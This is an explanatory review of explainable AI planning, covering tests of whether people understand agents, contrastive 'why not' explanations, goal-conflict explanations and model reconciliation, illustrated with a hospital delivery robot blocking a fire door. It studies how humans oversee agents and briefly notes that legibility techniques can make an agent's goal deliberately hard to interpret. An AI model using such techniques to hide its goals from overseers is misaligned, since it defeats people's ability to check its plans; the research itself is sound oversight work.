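People who correctly predict what a robot will do can still misjudge whether it is safe. A nurse could correctly predict that the robot will wait outside the lift for two minutes, but not realise that it will be blocking a fire door. To be informative about safety, a prediction test must also include situations where safe and unsafe robots behave differently.

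### Detecting planted faults

Researchers can also measure understanding by breaking an agent on purpose and seeing whether people recognise that something is wrong. Rachum and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this kind. In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio built agents with known weaknesses for the game Frogger, and asked people to work out from visual summaries what each agent could and could not do. In 2021, Olson and colleagues used an agent that played the game Space Invaders but could not see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw altered game scenes designed to explain the agent's choices.

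The main advantage of planted faults is that the researcher knows the right answer. But people who expect a fault may check more carefully than a nurse would on an ordinary shift. Researchers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of.

### Repairing a broken agent

Rachum and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is meant to compare methods of explaining agents that learn by trial and reward. So far it consists of a design and hypotheses, with no results.

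The researchers would first plant a fault in an agent. Their examples include a data centre cooling controller with a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a controller that learned in summer weather but now has to work in winter. They would then give the broken agent and one explanation method to a developer. This would be a language model that writes code, which is much cheaper and faster than hiring people. The model could use the explanation method repeatedly to test ideas about the fault. It could also read the agent's code, run experiments, retrain the agent and submit a repair.

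The score compares the agent's performance P after the repair with its performance when broken and when it had no fault:

```
repair score = (P after repair − P broken) / (P without fault − P broken)
```

The main version of the score sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Suppose the hospital robot delivers on time on 95% of trips when it works properly and on 55% when it has a fault. If a repair raises the faulty robot's rate to 85%, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. The coding model might have reached 75% without an explanation, which would score 0.5. In that case, the explanation method would get credit only for the difference of 0.25.

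For comparison, Rachum and colleagues would also tell the coding model in plain words what the fault is. If the model still could not fully repair the agent, the remaining difficulty would be in the engineering, not the diagnosis. They expect some explanation methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method that helps a coding model may not help a person, and they suggest comparing the model's results with those of about 12 people who know software. That would still leave out the nurse, who can't retrain a robot. Laypeople can make some repairs, though. Rachum and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi in which non-experts corrected an agent that played Super Mario Bros. The repair score is informative about safety only if the measure of performance includes safety, not just punctual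 delivery.

### Counting both kinds of error

Of all these tests, the detection of planted faults comes closest to what a nurse has to do when approving a plan. Its results can still be misleading if researchers report only how many answers were right. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 plans, of which 10 are unsafe, and has to approve or reject each one. Here are the results with two different displays, and the results of approving everything without looking:

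| | Display A | Display B | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plans approved, out of 90 | 81 | 81 | 90 |
| Unsafe plans approved, out of 10 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Unsafe share of approved plans | 8.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 89% | 90% |

The detection rate is the share of unsafe plans that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe plans that the reviewer rejects. Display B is far better than display A, but their accuracy differs by only five percentage points. Approving every plan is more accurate than using either display because most plans are safe. Researchers therefore have to report the two rates separately.

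A high detection rate is not enough on its own either, since a reviewer who rejects every plan catches every unsafe one. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the cases apart, or sensitivity (d′), from the amount of evidence a person requires before raising an alarm, or criterion (c). Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas, where H is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate:

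```
d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
c  = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]
```

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes about −1.28. Sensitivity is 0.76 with display A and 2.12 with display B. If a reviewer using display A became more suspicious but no better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, with c falling from 0.90 to 0, the detection rate would rise sharply to about 65%, but the reviewer would also reject about 35% of the safe plans.

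Benk and Miller found a change of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. People with more knowledge of the task were better at telling the cases apart, but the amount of evidence they required was no more stable. Language models can shift in a similar way when they do the reviewing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that more detailed accounts of an assistant's work raised one model's false-alarm rate from 58% to 96%.

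### Designing a sound study

Suppose the hospital wants to test whether photographs of the robot's stops help ward staff reject unsafe plans. The study needs both safe and unsafe plans, preferably in pairs that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. In one plan, the robot might wait in front of the fire door, and in the other, two metres to the side. Before the study starts, someone who knows the building, such as a fire officer, should decide which plans are unsafe.

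All participants would see the steps of each plan. One group would see only the steps, a second would also see an empty explanation, such as "The robot has chosen a suitable route for this delivery," and a third would also see the photographs. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group with no explanation because it shows how well people do by guessing or by using what they already know. If the photograph group does better than the group with no explanation but no better than the group with the empty one, the improvement probably comes from being given something extra to read or look at.

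A test should include a realistic share of unsafe plans, because people search differently when they rarely find anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage scans. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was nothing to find, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Reviewing a plan is a different task, but a study in which half the plans are unsafe could easily overstate the share of unsafe plans a nurse would catch in practice.

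Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each decision whether it was right. Nurses seldom get such prompt feedback, so the study should not provide it either.

The participants should be ward staff or other laypeople, because engineers know too much about robots and language models may not be good substitutes. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026) tested two language models in place of lay readers. Fluent explanations of energy forecasts raised the models' stated confidence but not their accuracy. People may react differently, so the same test is worth running with them.

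Participants should also state how confident they are in each decision, so that researchers can compare confidence with correctness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an agent often reported high confidence after missing a hidden defect. If the photographs made nurses more confident but no more accurate, the hospital might be better off without the photographs, because a confident nurse is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

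Finally, the study needs enough people. A gap at least as large as the one between displays A and B, with 3 and 8 unsafe plans caught out of 10, would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the displays were equally good. Smaller differences need much more data. For an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 75%, researchers need about 150 decisions on unsafe plans in each group. If each person reviews 20 plans, two of them unsafe, each group needs 75 people, or 225 across three groups. The real number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If only one plan in 100 were unsafe, each group would need 750 people. Researchers may therefore have to include a higher share of unsafe plans than the hospital would see, and check separately how far detection falls when unsafe plans are rarer.

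## How does a planner explain why it chose one plan over another?

### What each step is for

A planner that searches a written model can use the same model to explain its plans. The simplest explanation gives the purpose of each action, which is to produce a fact that a later action, or the goal, requires. Planning researchers call such a connection a causal link. The hospital robot's trip to Ward B has three of them:

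```
load medicine        → robot has medicine → hand over medicine
take service passage → robot at Ward B    → hand over medicine
hand over medicine   → medicine delivered → goal
```

A program can find these links by working backwards. It starts with the goal, finds the action that achieves it, checks what that action requires, and does the same for each requirement until it reaches facts that were already true, such as the passage being open. If a nurse asks why the robot loads the medicine first, the answer is that the robot must have the medicine before it can hand it over.

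Causal links also reveal useless steps. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses Fink and Yang's 1992 definition, which calls an action justified if the plan would no longer reach the goal without it. If the robot drove to its charging dock and back with a full battery, no later step would depend on the detour, and a nurse could reasonably ask what it was for.

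The links include only effects that something later in the plan needs. No later step needs a blocked fire door, so this kind of explanation would leave it out even if an engineer had added it to the model.

Causal links also don't explain why the planner preferred this plan. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) distinguishes describing how a plan works from explaining why the planner suggests it. The main corridor leads to Ward B too, so a plan that used it would have the same three links.

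### The questions people ask

To find out what people ask when they see a plan, Krarup and colleagues showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In one of the plans, a family crosses a river by boat. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. In 151 of those, they compared the plan with an alternative, though often only by implication. They asked why an action was in the plan 75 times, why the plan used one action rather than another 35 times, and why an action was missing 17 times. The other 24 questions were about timing or order.

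For two of the three animations, the researchers told people to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which encourages "why" questions. The first animation came without that instruction, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were also "why" questions.

People may ask different questions when a system is new. Krarup and colleagues mention a drilling planner whose users at first asked mostly general questions, to check that its model was correct, and then asked about particular actions once they trusted the model. A nurse who first meets the hospital robot years after its installation may never ask the general questions.

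### Turning "why not?" into a planning problem

A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why not take the main corridor?" by working out what would happen if the robot did. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, describe a program that does this with whatever planner produced the original plan:

1. The user picks a question about the plan.
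2. The program turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must use the main corridor", and adds it to a copy of the model.
3. The planner solves the new problem.
4. A validator checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The user compares the two plans and can ask another question about either of them.

Most planning languages have no direct way to state that a plan must contain a certain action. Krarup and colleagues get around this by giving the action an extra effect and making that effect part of the goal. In the simplified notation used for the hospital robot, the result looks like this:

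```
action: take-main-corridor
  precondition: (at robot pharmacy) and (open main-corridor)
  effect:       (at robot ward-b) and not (at robot pharmacy)
                and (used main-corridor)
  cost:         4 minutes

goal: (delivered medicine) and (used main-corridor)
```

To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start and that the action would make false, such as "passage not used". It then requires the fact to be still true at the end.

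Krarup and colleagues write Π for the model, φ for the constraint and Π × φ for the restricted model. Every plan for Π × φ must also be a plan for Π that satisfies φ. This is a useful safeguard because a question can rule plans out but can't make a forbidden plan acceptable. If the robot's model forbids entering the operating theatre, no question from a nurse will produce a plan that goes through it.

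When the robot's planner is required to use the corridor, it finds no solution, because its model lists the corridor as closed and includes no action that opens it. If the screen shows this reason, a nurse who knows that the cleaners have left can ask someone to correct the corridor's status in the model.

### Comparing the two plans

When the planner does find an alternative, the user sees both plans side by side. Cashmore and colleagues use the example of a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put two pallets on the right shelves. The best plan takes 20 minutes, but it looks odd because Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The planner returns a 23.5-minute plan in which Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back down and leaves Jerry to deliver it as before. The longer time doesn't answer the user's question, because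 the user wanted to know what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet.

Krarup and colleagues also asked the planner a similar question by requiring Tom to pick up the pallet at some point, but not necessarily at that moment. This time Tom delivered it himself, and the plan again took 23.5 minutes, so the original plan was faster.

The way a program forces the planner to follow an alternative can change the answer considerably. Borgo and colleagues give an example with two packages, two trucks and two drivers, where the user wants to know whether one truck would be enough. When the program only required the first truck to carry a package that had been on the second, the planner swapped the packages and still used both trucks. In a version where one driver starts a long walk away, the program kept the early part of the plan and replanned only what came after the change. The new plan used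 one truck, but the distant driver still walked over to join it, and the deliveries took 186 time units. When the program replanned the early part as well, one driver made all the deliveries in 104 time units. A user who saw only the slower plan would think using one truck is much worse than it is.

One possible remedy is to require that the suggested action contribute to the goal through a chain of causal links. Krarup and colleagues tried this with a request for Tom to prepare a shelf that nobody needed. Without the requirement, Tom prepared the shelf, the robots ignored it, and the plan took 23 minutes. With the requirement, Tom put a pallet on the shelf, picked the pallet up again and carried on, and the plan took 29 minutes. This made the shelf part of a causal chain, but the plan was no more sensible.

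The comparison can also show that the planner's own plan was not the best. Krarup and colleagues tested the method with 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems. In the harder problems, many of the forced changes produced better plans than the original. One change shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171. Planners for large problems often return the best plan they can find in the time available, so asking "why not?" can help users improve a plan as well as understand it.

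Krarup and colleagues also tried their program with 20 volunteers, who used it to study the warehouse plan. All could ask questions and see the alternative plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The statistical test appears to treat each person's several ratings as independent, so the difference is less certain than the reported figures imply. Most volunteers were students, engineers, software developers or academics. The study measured how satisfied people were with the explanations but didn't test whether they could spot a bad plan. Several participants wanted the program to explain the logic behind a change as well as show it, and one asked for the answer "in the format of a sentence".

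### When the planner finds no alternative

"No plan found" can mean that no plan exists or that the planner ran out of time. In tests by Krarup and colleagues, 86 of the 840 questions received no plan within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. They had already excluded questions that were provably impossible, so they could not say whether a plan existed for these 86. A nurse who reads "The robot can't avoid the passage" needs to know whether the planner proved this or ran out of time.

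The problem is worse for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change. One example is a delivery robot whose model includes a battery that drains as it drives. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), extends contrastive explanation to such systems. Users can ask, for example, why an action happens so early or so often. In general, no algorithm can determine whether a hybrid planning problem has a solution. Sarwar therefore adds a separate check that examines what the system could do within a fixed bound and can prove that no plan exists within that bound.

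Even a proof doesn't identify the obstacle. Krarup and colleagues leave this problem to other work, including a 2010 proposal by Göbelbecker and colleagues to look for "excuses". These are changes to the situation that would make the task solvable. The hospital robot's excuse would be "If the main corridor were open, I could use it and arrive in 4 minutes." This is more useful to a nurse than a bare refusal because it identifies a fact the nurse can check.

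*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025), by Sarwar and Ray, explains why no plan works by finding a point that every successful plan would have to pass but that the system can't reach. If all routes to Ward B went through one locked door, the system would give that door as the explanation, and the nurse would not need to read about each failed route.

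### Wishes that cannot all come true

People often want more than a plan can deliver. Suppose a nurse has four wishes for the robot's next trip:

- **A:** The medicine reaches Ward B within 10 minutes.
- **B:** The robot first drops off a blood sample, which adds 2 minutes.
- **C:** The robot first returns some linen, which also adds 2 minutes.
- **D:** The robot keeps out of the service passage.

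The passage takes 7 minutes, so the robot has time for only one of the two errands. It also can't satisfy both A and D, because the corridor is closed. If the robot's plan satisfies A and B, and the nurse asks why it doesn't return the linen, the best answer is that returning the linen would make the medicine late unless the robot skipped the blood sample.

Eifler et al. (2020) developed this kind of answer in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*. They respond to "Why doesn't the plan do this?" by naming the goals the user would have to give up if it did. Re-planning produces one alternative plan, but this answer covers every possible plan from the same starting situation, so it can't mislead the user with a single badly chosen example.

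The method looks for the smallest sets of wishes that conflict. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, define a minimal unsolvable goal subset as a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy in full, but that some plan can satisfy once any one wish is dropped. The nurse has two such sets, {A, B, C} and {A, D}. The set {A, B, D} also conflicts, but it isn't minimal because the conflict remains without B.

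The nurse can also use these sets to find a solution, which has to drop at least one wish from every conflict. The nurse can drop A alone, or D together with either B or C. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which adds a chat interface to such explanations, calls these choices minimal correction sets.

In a follow-up, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler and colleagues made the computation much faster and added wishes about the course of events, such as one delivery happening before another. Someone still has to enter the wishes. In Eifler and Hoffmann's tool, experts can write them as logical formulas or prepare fill-in-the-blank sentences for other users. Laypeople get a simplified version with a fixed list of wishes, so someone has to think of the important ones in advance.

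Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested whether such answers help people without planning expertise in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They recruited crowd workers for three tasks: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and collecting data with a Mars rover. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and people earned a bonus for finding a plan with a high total. For each task, 50 people could ask why a plan didn't satisfy a wish, and 50 could only try different combinations.

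On average, people who could ask questions found better plans in all three tasks. Their advantage was statistically clear throughout the family task and in the second half of the package task, but not in the rover task, which had 102 minimal conflicts. The researchers excluded people who had access to the questions but never used them, which probably made the explanations look more helpful than they would be for everyone. About a quarter of first-time users dropped out. The results still show that laypeople can use information about conflicts to make better trade-offs. But the points measured how well a plan fulfilled listed wishes, so the study did not test whether people notice unlisted dangers.

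When the researchers asked the other group what explanations they would have liked, 14% of the answers were about the rules of the task. One person wanted to know whether a package could "be left somewhere that another truck could pick it up". Explanations based on conflicts between wishes don't answer such questions, because they treat the rules as given.

### Shorter answers for belief-desire-intention agents

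Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose from plans that a programmer has written for each goal. A "belief" is a stored fact and a "desire" is a goal the program is pursuing. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a way to explain these agents' choices without making a new plan. The program lists all the reasons for an action, then removes those that don't help to explain why the agent chose it over the alternative.

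Winikoff's example is an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It needs a staff card for the kitchen, so it begins by fetching its own. The full explanation contains six reasons, including that the colleague is out and that the agent ranks the kitchen above the shop. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the explanation contains only two of these reasons, that its own card was available and that it ranks using that card above borrowing.

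In 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, contrastive explanations shortened the full explanation more when it was longer. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one was.

Winikoff then ran an online experiment and analysed the answers of 104 people. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. All three groups judged the same six situations, three with a robot making pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, all participants saw both kinds of explanation and said which they preferred.

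They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. One contrastive explanation they disliked was "I did this because I have a spatula," given for flipping a pancake with a spatula. The program had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so its explanation left out that the first side was ready. That explanation would not have helped people who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

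Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but neither kind clearly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read nothing. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may put people off. Some of the drone results may also have a simpler cause. In two situations, the drone had to deliver supplies but the full explanation mentioned guiding a rescuer, which may have seemed like a mistake.

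It matters more for safety that the agent acted correctly in all six situations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation would help people recognise a wrong action. One example shows how a shorter answer can omit a warning. A drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The full explanation mentioned the low battery, while the contrastive one said only that the drone could not charge because it was not yet at the station. That correctly answers why the drone was flying and not charging, but a rescuer relying on the drone would probably want to know about the battery.

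Winikoff also cites a 2021 study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues that did include failures. Contrastive explanations did not clearly improve participants' understanding, but made them better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. The participants already knew something had gone wrong, whereas a nurse approving a plan has to find the problem first.

### Can "why not?" reveal an unsafe plan?

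Suppose the nurse asks the hospital robot, "Why not wait somewhere else?" The program can't turn this question into a constraint because, in the robot's model, the trip through the passage is a single action and waiting isn't a separate one. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary of actions, facts and objects.

Now suppose an engineer adds two waiting places to the model. The trip takes 7 minutes if the robot waits by the lift and 8 if it waits in an alcove. The planner can now answer the nurse's question, and the screen shows that both plans deliver the medicine on time and that waiting by the lift is a minute faster. A nurse who has forgotten about the fire door could easily conclude that the robot is right to wait by the lift. The comparison is accurate, but it covers only time, so it makes the unsafe plan look better.

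The screen would also have to compare the plans on safety. Krarup and colleagues mention an extension from 2020 that does something similar for ethics. It uses a moral principle and values that somebody has assigned to actions and facts to determine whether each plan is permissible. If the hospital added "keeps fire doors clear" to the comparison, the nurse would immediately see which plan was better. But a hospital that had thought of this could also make it a rule for the planner, which would then never produce the unsafe plan.

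Eifler and colleagues' method can also treat safety rules as wishes. If the alcove were so far away that the trip took 11 minutes, the program would report that the robot can't both keep the fire door clear and deliver within 10 minutes. The hospital could then extend the deadline or change the route. Without this information, staff might blame the robot for being late and ask an engineer to remove the fire door rule.

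These methods work only if someone thinks to ask about the right alternative. People in the warehouse study asked between one and ten questions each, and a plan usually has many more alternatives than that. Borgo and colleagues make this easier by showing the user a list of the other actions possible at a given point. A nurse who sees "Wait in the alcove" on the list might remember the fire door. But the list contains only actions in the model, and a nurse who sees nothing strange about the plan has little reason to open the list.

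Re-planning may be more useful for safety if an engineer asks the planner directly for a plan that leads to the bad outcome. Once the model includes the fire door, for example, the engineer could require a plan that blocks it. If the planner finds one, the rules allow the robot to block the door, and the plan shows how. If a program proves that no such plan exists, then according to the model the robot can't block the door, at least for that starting situation and goal. A search that runs out of time doesn't show whether such a plan exists. Nurses could help by suggesting what the robot must never do, without having to guess what the planner might have done instead.

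Each answer still applies to only one planning problem. Krarup and colleagues warn that constraints that lead to a satisfactory plan may not do so if the starting situation or goal is different.

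## What if the person, the planner and the world disagree?

A nurse who believes the main corridor is open will wonder why the hospital robot takes the slower service passage. The planning model lists the corridor as closed, so the robot's plan is the fastest one in the model, but not according to the nurse's beliefs. Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the user's beliefs about the task until the plan makes sense to them. Here, telling the nurse that the corridor is closed is enough.

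Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They argued that earlier programs had explained plans only in terms of the planner's model, which suits a developer who knows that model but not a user with different beliefs. Krarup and colleagues point out that contrastive questions instead add constraints to the planning problem, without changing the user's model.

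### Finding the smallest correction

The method needs two models in the same notation: the planner's model, M_P, and an estimate of the user's, M_U. A program splits each model into single statements, such as "the corridor is open at the start" or "taking the passage costs 7 minutes", and compares the two lists. An explanation is a set E of changes to the user's list. Each change either adds a statement from the planner's list or removes one that the planner's list lacks, so it always brings the user's model closer to the planner's. The problem is then:

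```
Given:  a plan π that is optimal in the planner's model,
        C(π, M_P) = C*(M_P)
Find:   the smallest set of changes E for which
        C(π, M_U + E) = C*(M_U + E)
```

Here C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M. The trip through the passage takes 7 minutes in both models. No plan is faster in the planner's model, but in the nurse's model the fastest plan uses the corridor and takes 4 minutes. Removing the statement that the corridor is open raises the lowest cost in the nurse's model to 7, so the robot's plan becomes optimal there too. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest sufficient set of changes a minimally complete explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning agents that work with people, also defines an explanation as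 a change to the user's model that makes the plan optimal there.

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose there is also a route through the courtyard, and the nurse is wrong about all three routes:

| Route | Planner's model | Nurse's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Closed | Open, 4 minutes |
| Service passage | Open, 7 minutes | Open, 5 minutes |
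| Courtyard | Locked | Open, 6 minutes |

Once the nurse knows that the corridor is closed, the passage seems fastest, at 5 minutes. But if the nurse later learns that the passage takes 7 minutes, the courtyard seems faster and the robot's choice looks wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal for the user and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the user learns about later.

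Chakraborti and colleagues compare these two kinds of explanation with two simpler ones. For the nurse, the four would look like this:

| Kind of explanation | Corrections | Plan looks best now | Plan still looks best after later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences about the plan's own actions | Passage takes 7 minutes | No | No |
| Minimally complete | Corridor closed | Yes | Not always |
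| Minimally monotonic | Corridor closed, courtyard locked | Yes | Yes |
| All differences | All three | Yes | Yes |

The shortest explanation that justifies a plan to a user may stop working when the user learns more, and adding facts to it doesn't always produce the shortest explanation that will keep working. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. If a user doesn't see why Fetch tucks in its arm, one fact is enough to explain it: moving requires a tucked arm. Later, the user may learn that moving also requires a lowered torso. The plan then seems to lack a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The shortest explanation that keeps working, called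 a minimally monotonic explanation, consists of two different facts: tucking in the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program tries single changes, then pairs and so on, checking each time whether the plan has become optimal. In tests on block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, these explanations contained two or three changes, and minimally monotonic ones contained three to five. In package-delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five changes. The search can be slow. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that finding minimal explanations is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than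 NP. Roughly, the program has to find a set of corrections and also show that no better plan exists once the user accepts them.

### Estimating what the user believes

*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) stresses that the user's model in these calculations is only the robot's approximation of what the user believes. The paper extends the method to cases where the program is unsure of those beliefs. The program can look for one explanation that works for every model the user might have, or it can first ask questions to narrow down the possibilities. If the hospital doesn't know whether its nurses have heard about the locked courtyard, the robot could mention the lock to everyone, which would waste some people's time, or ask each nurse.

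The basic method also assumes that the user can find the best plan in any given model as well as the planner can. A nurse can probably do this with three routes, but not with a schedule for forty robots. Several explanations can also be equally short. Sreedharan and colleagues report that people still interpret such explanations differently, and that in an earlier study people preferred those about the effects of actions.

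### What people did with these explanations

A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, while a commander outside had the original one. Rubble had blocked some of the paths on the commander's map, and new paths had opened.

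In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve people could mark as much as they liked, and most marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations. In both groups, more people agreed that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the costs of different routes. Because the researchers told everyone to mark the map, the study can't show whether people would choose this kind of explanation on their own.

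In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best one or just one that worked. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. But Sreedharan and colleagues report, in their account of the same study, that about 40% of the time participants didn't ask for one even though the route was not the best on their map. They suggest that people often didn't work out that a better route seemed to exist.

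The researchers also warned participants that they would lose 400 points if they accepted a route that the robot could not follow, but the robot could follow every route. Its map was also always right. So the study is good evidence that people can understand true corrections, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a false one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. That was reasonable in this building, but similar explanations might also have increased their trust in a robot with a bad map.

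### Plans that people already expect

A planner can avoid the need for an explanation by choosing an explicable plan, one that is optimal or close to optimal in the user's model. The plan must still work in the planner's model, so the robot can't take a corridor that is completely closed. But if the cleaners let the robot edge past them, it could take the corridor, as the nurse expects. The trip might then take 9 minutes, 2 minutes longer than through the passage.

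Matching people's expectations raised plan costs much more in the search-and-rescue study. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. The plans people expected had an average cost of 16 and needed no corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. These averages come from partly different maps, so the comparison is rough. Participants asked for explanations less often when they saw an expected plan, but they still asked about a third of the time.

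Legible planning has a related aim, which is to make the agent's goal easy to recognise early on. If Wards B and C open off the same lobby, a robot on its way to Ward B could move to Ward B's side at once, although the shortest path runs down the middle. The route would be a few metres longer, but people waiting at Ward C would know sooner that the robot was not coming to them. The same techniques can hide a goal. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a planning framework that can produce behaviour that people expect or behaviour that is deliberately hard to interpret.

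Expected plans give people little reason to ask questions, which is a drawback for safety. A nurse who already knows that the corridor is closed will expect the robot to use the passage. The plan is then explicable without any extra effort, so the nurse has little reason to question it, even though the robot will block the fire door on the way. An expected plan also does not correct any of the user's mistaken beliefs.

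### When the planner's model is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the user's beliefs towards the planner's model, but doesn't test that model against the world. What happens depends on who is mistaken:

| Planner's model | Nurse's belief | Reality | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor closed | Corridor open | Closed | Corrects the nurse |
| Corridor closed | Corridor open | Open | Gives the nurse a false fact |
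| Corridor closed | Corridor closed | Open | None, because the two models agree |
| No fact about the fire door | No thought of the fire door | Robot blocks the door | None, because neither model includes the door |

In the second case, a nurse who has just seen the open corridor can still report the mistake. This works only if the nurse trusts what they saw more than the robot's screen and has someone to tell.

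If the planner and the nurse share an error, the program can't find it by comparing their models. Even an explanation that listed every difference between the models would leave out the fire door. The nurse would learn that the corridor is closed, be satisfied with the plan and let the robot go.

The method would not necessarily work better with a nurse who knows about the door. Suppose the nurse's model includes the rule that the robot may take the passage only if the fire door stays clear. The robot's plan breaks this rule, so it fails in the nurse's model and has infinite cost there. The planner's model has no such rule, so the program would treat the rule as one of the nurse's mistakes and include the correction "Taking the passage does not require a clear fire door" in its explanation. This correction accurately describes the planning model but is terrible advice. In practice, the program's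 estimate of the nurse's beliefs would probably leave out the rule too, since the engineers who forgot the door in one model are likely to forget it in the other.

The researchers who developed the method have acknowledged this limit. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that a person could accept an explanation or negotiate, for instance to get the robot's model updated. Sreedharan and colleagues state that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth", and that a fuller dialogue could cover cases where the robot is wrong. But their algorithms only compute changes to the user's model. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) allows for uncertainty about what the person believes, but assumes that the agent's own knowledge is "the ground truth of the domain".

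Developers can also use the comparison to improve a model. Sreedharan and colleagues mention a tool for developers who write planning models for conversation systems. It explains how the current model differs from the one the developer wants. The tool helps only with facts that the developer already wants in the model.

### Side effects that the model leaves out

The blocked fire door is a negative side effect, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives fast through puddles and splashes people on the pavement. If the car's model accounts for travel time but not for splashing pedestrians, driving fast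 is the optimal plan.

They give three reasons why an agent may lack this kind of knowledge. Side effects are hard to foresee, the agent may work in places unlike those where its developers tested it, and people's preferences are hard to write down. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after people in Asia began to use these machines. Similarly, a delivery robot tested in a warehouse without fire doors could cause problems that emerge only when it works in a building that has them.

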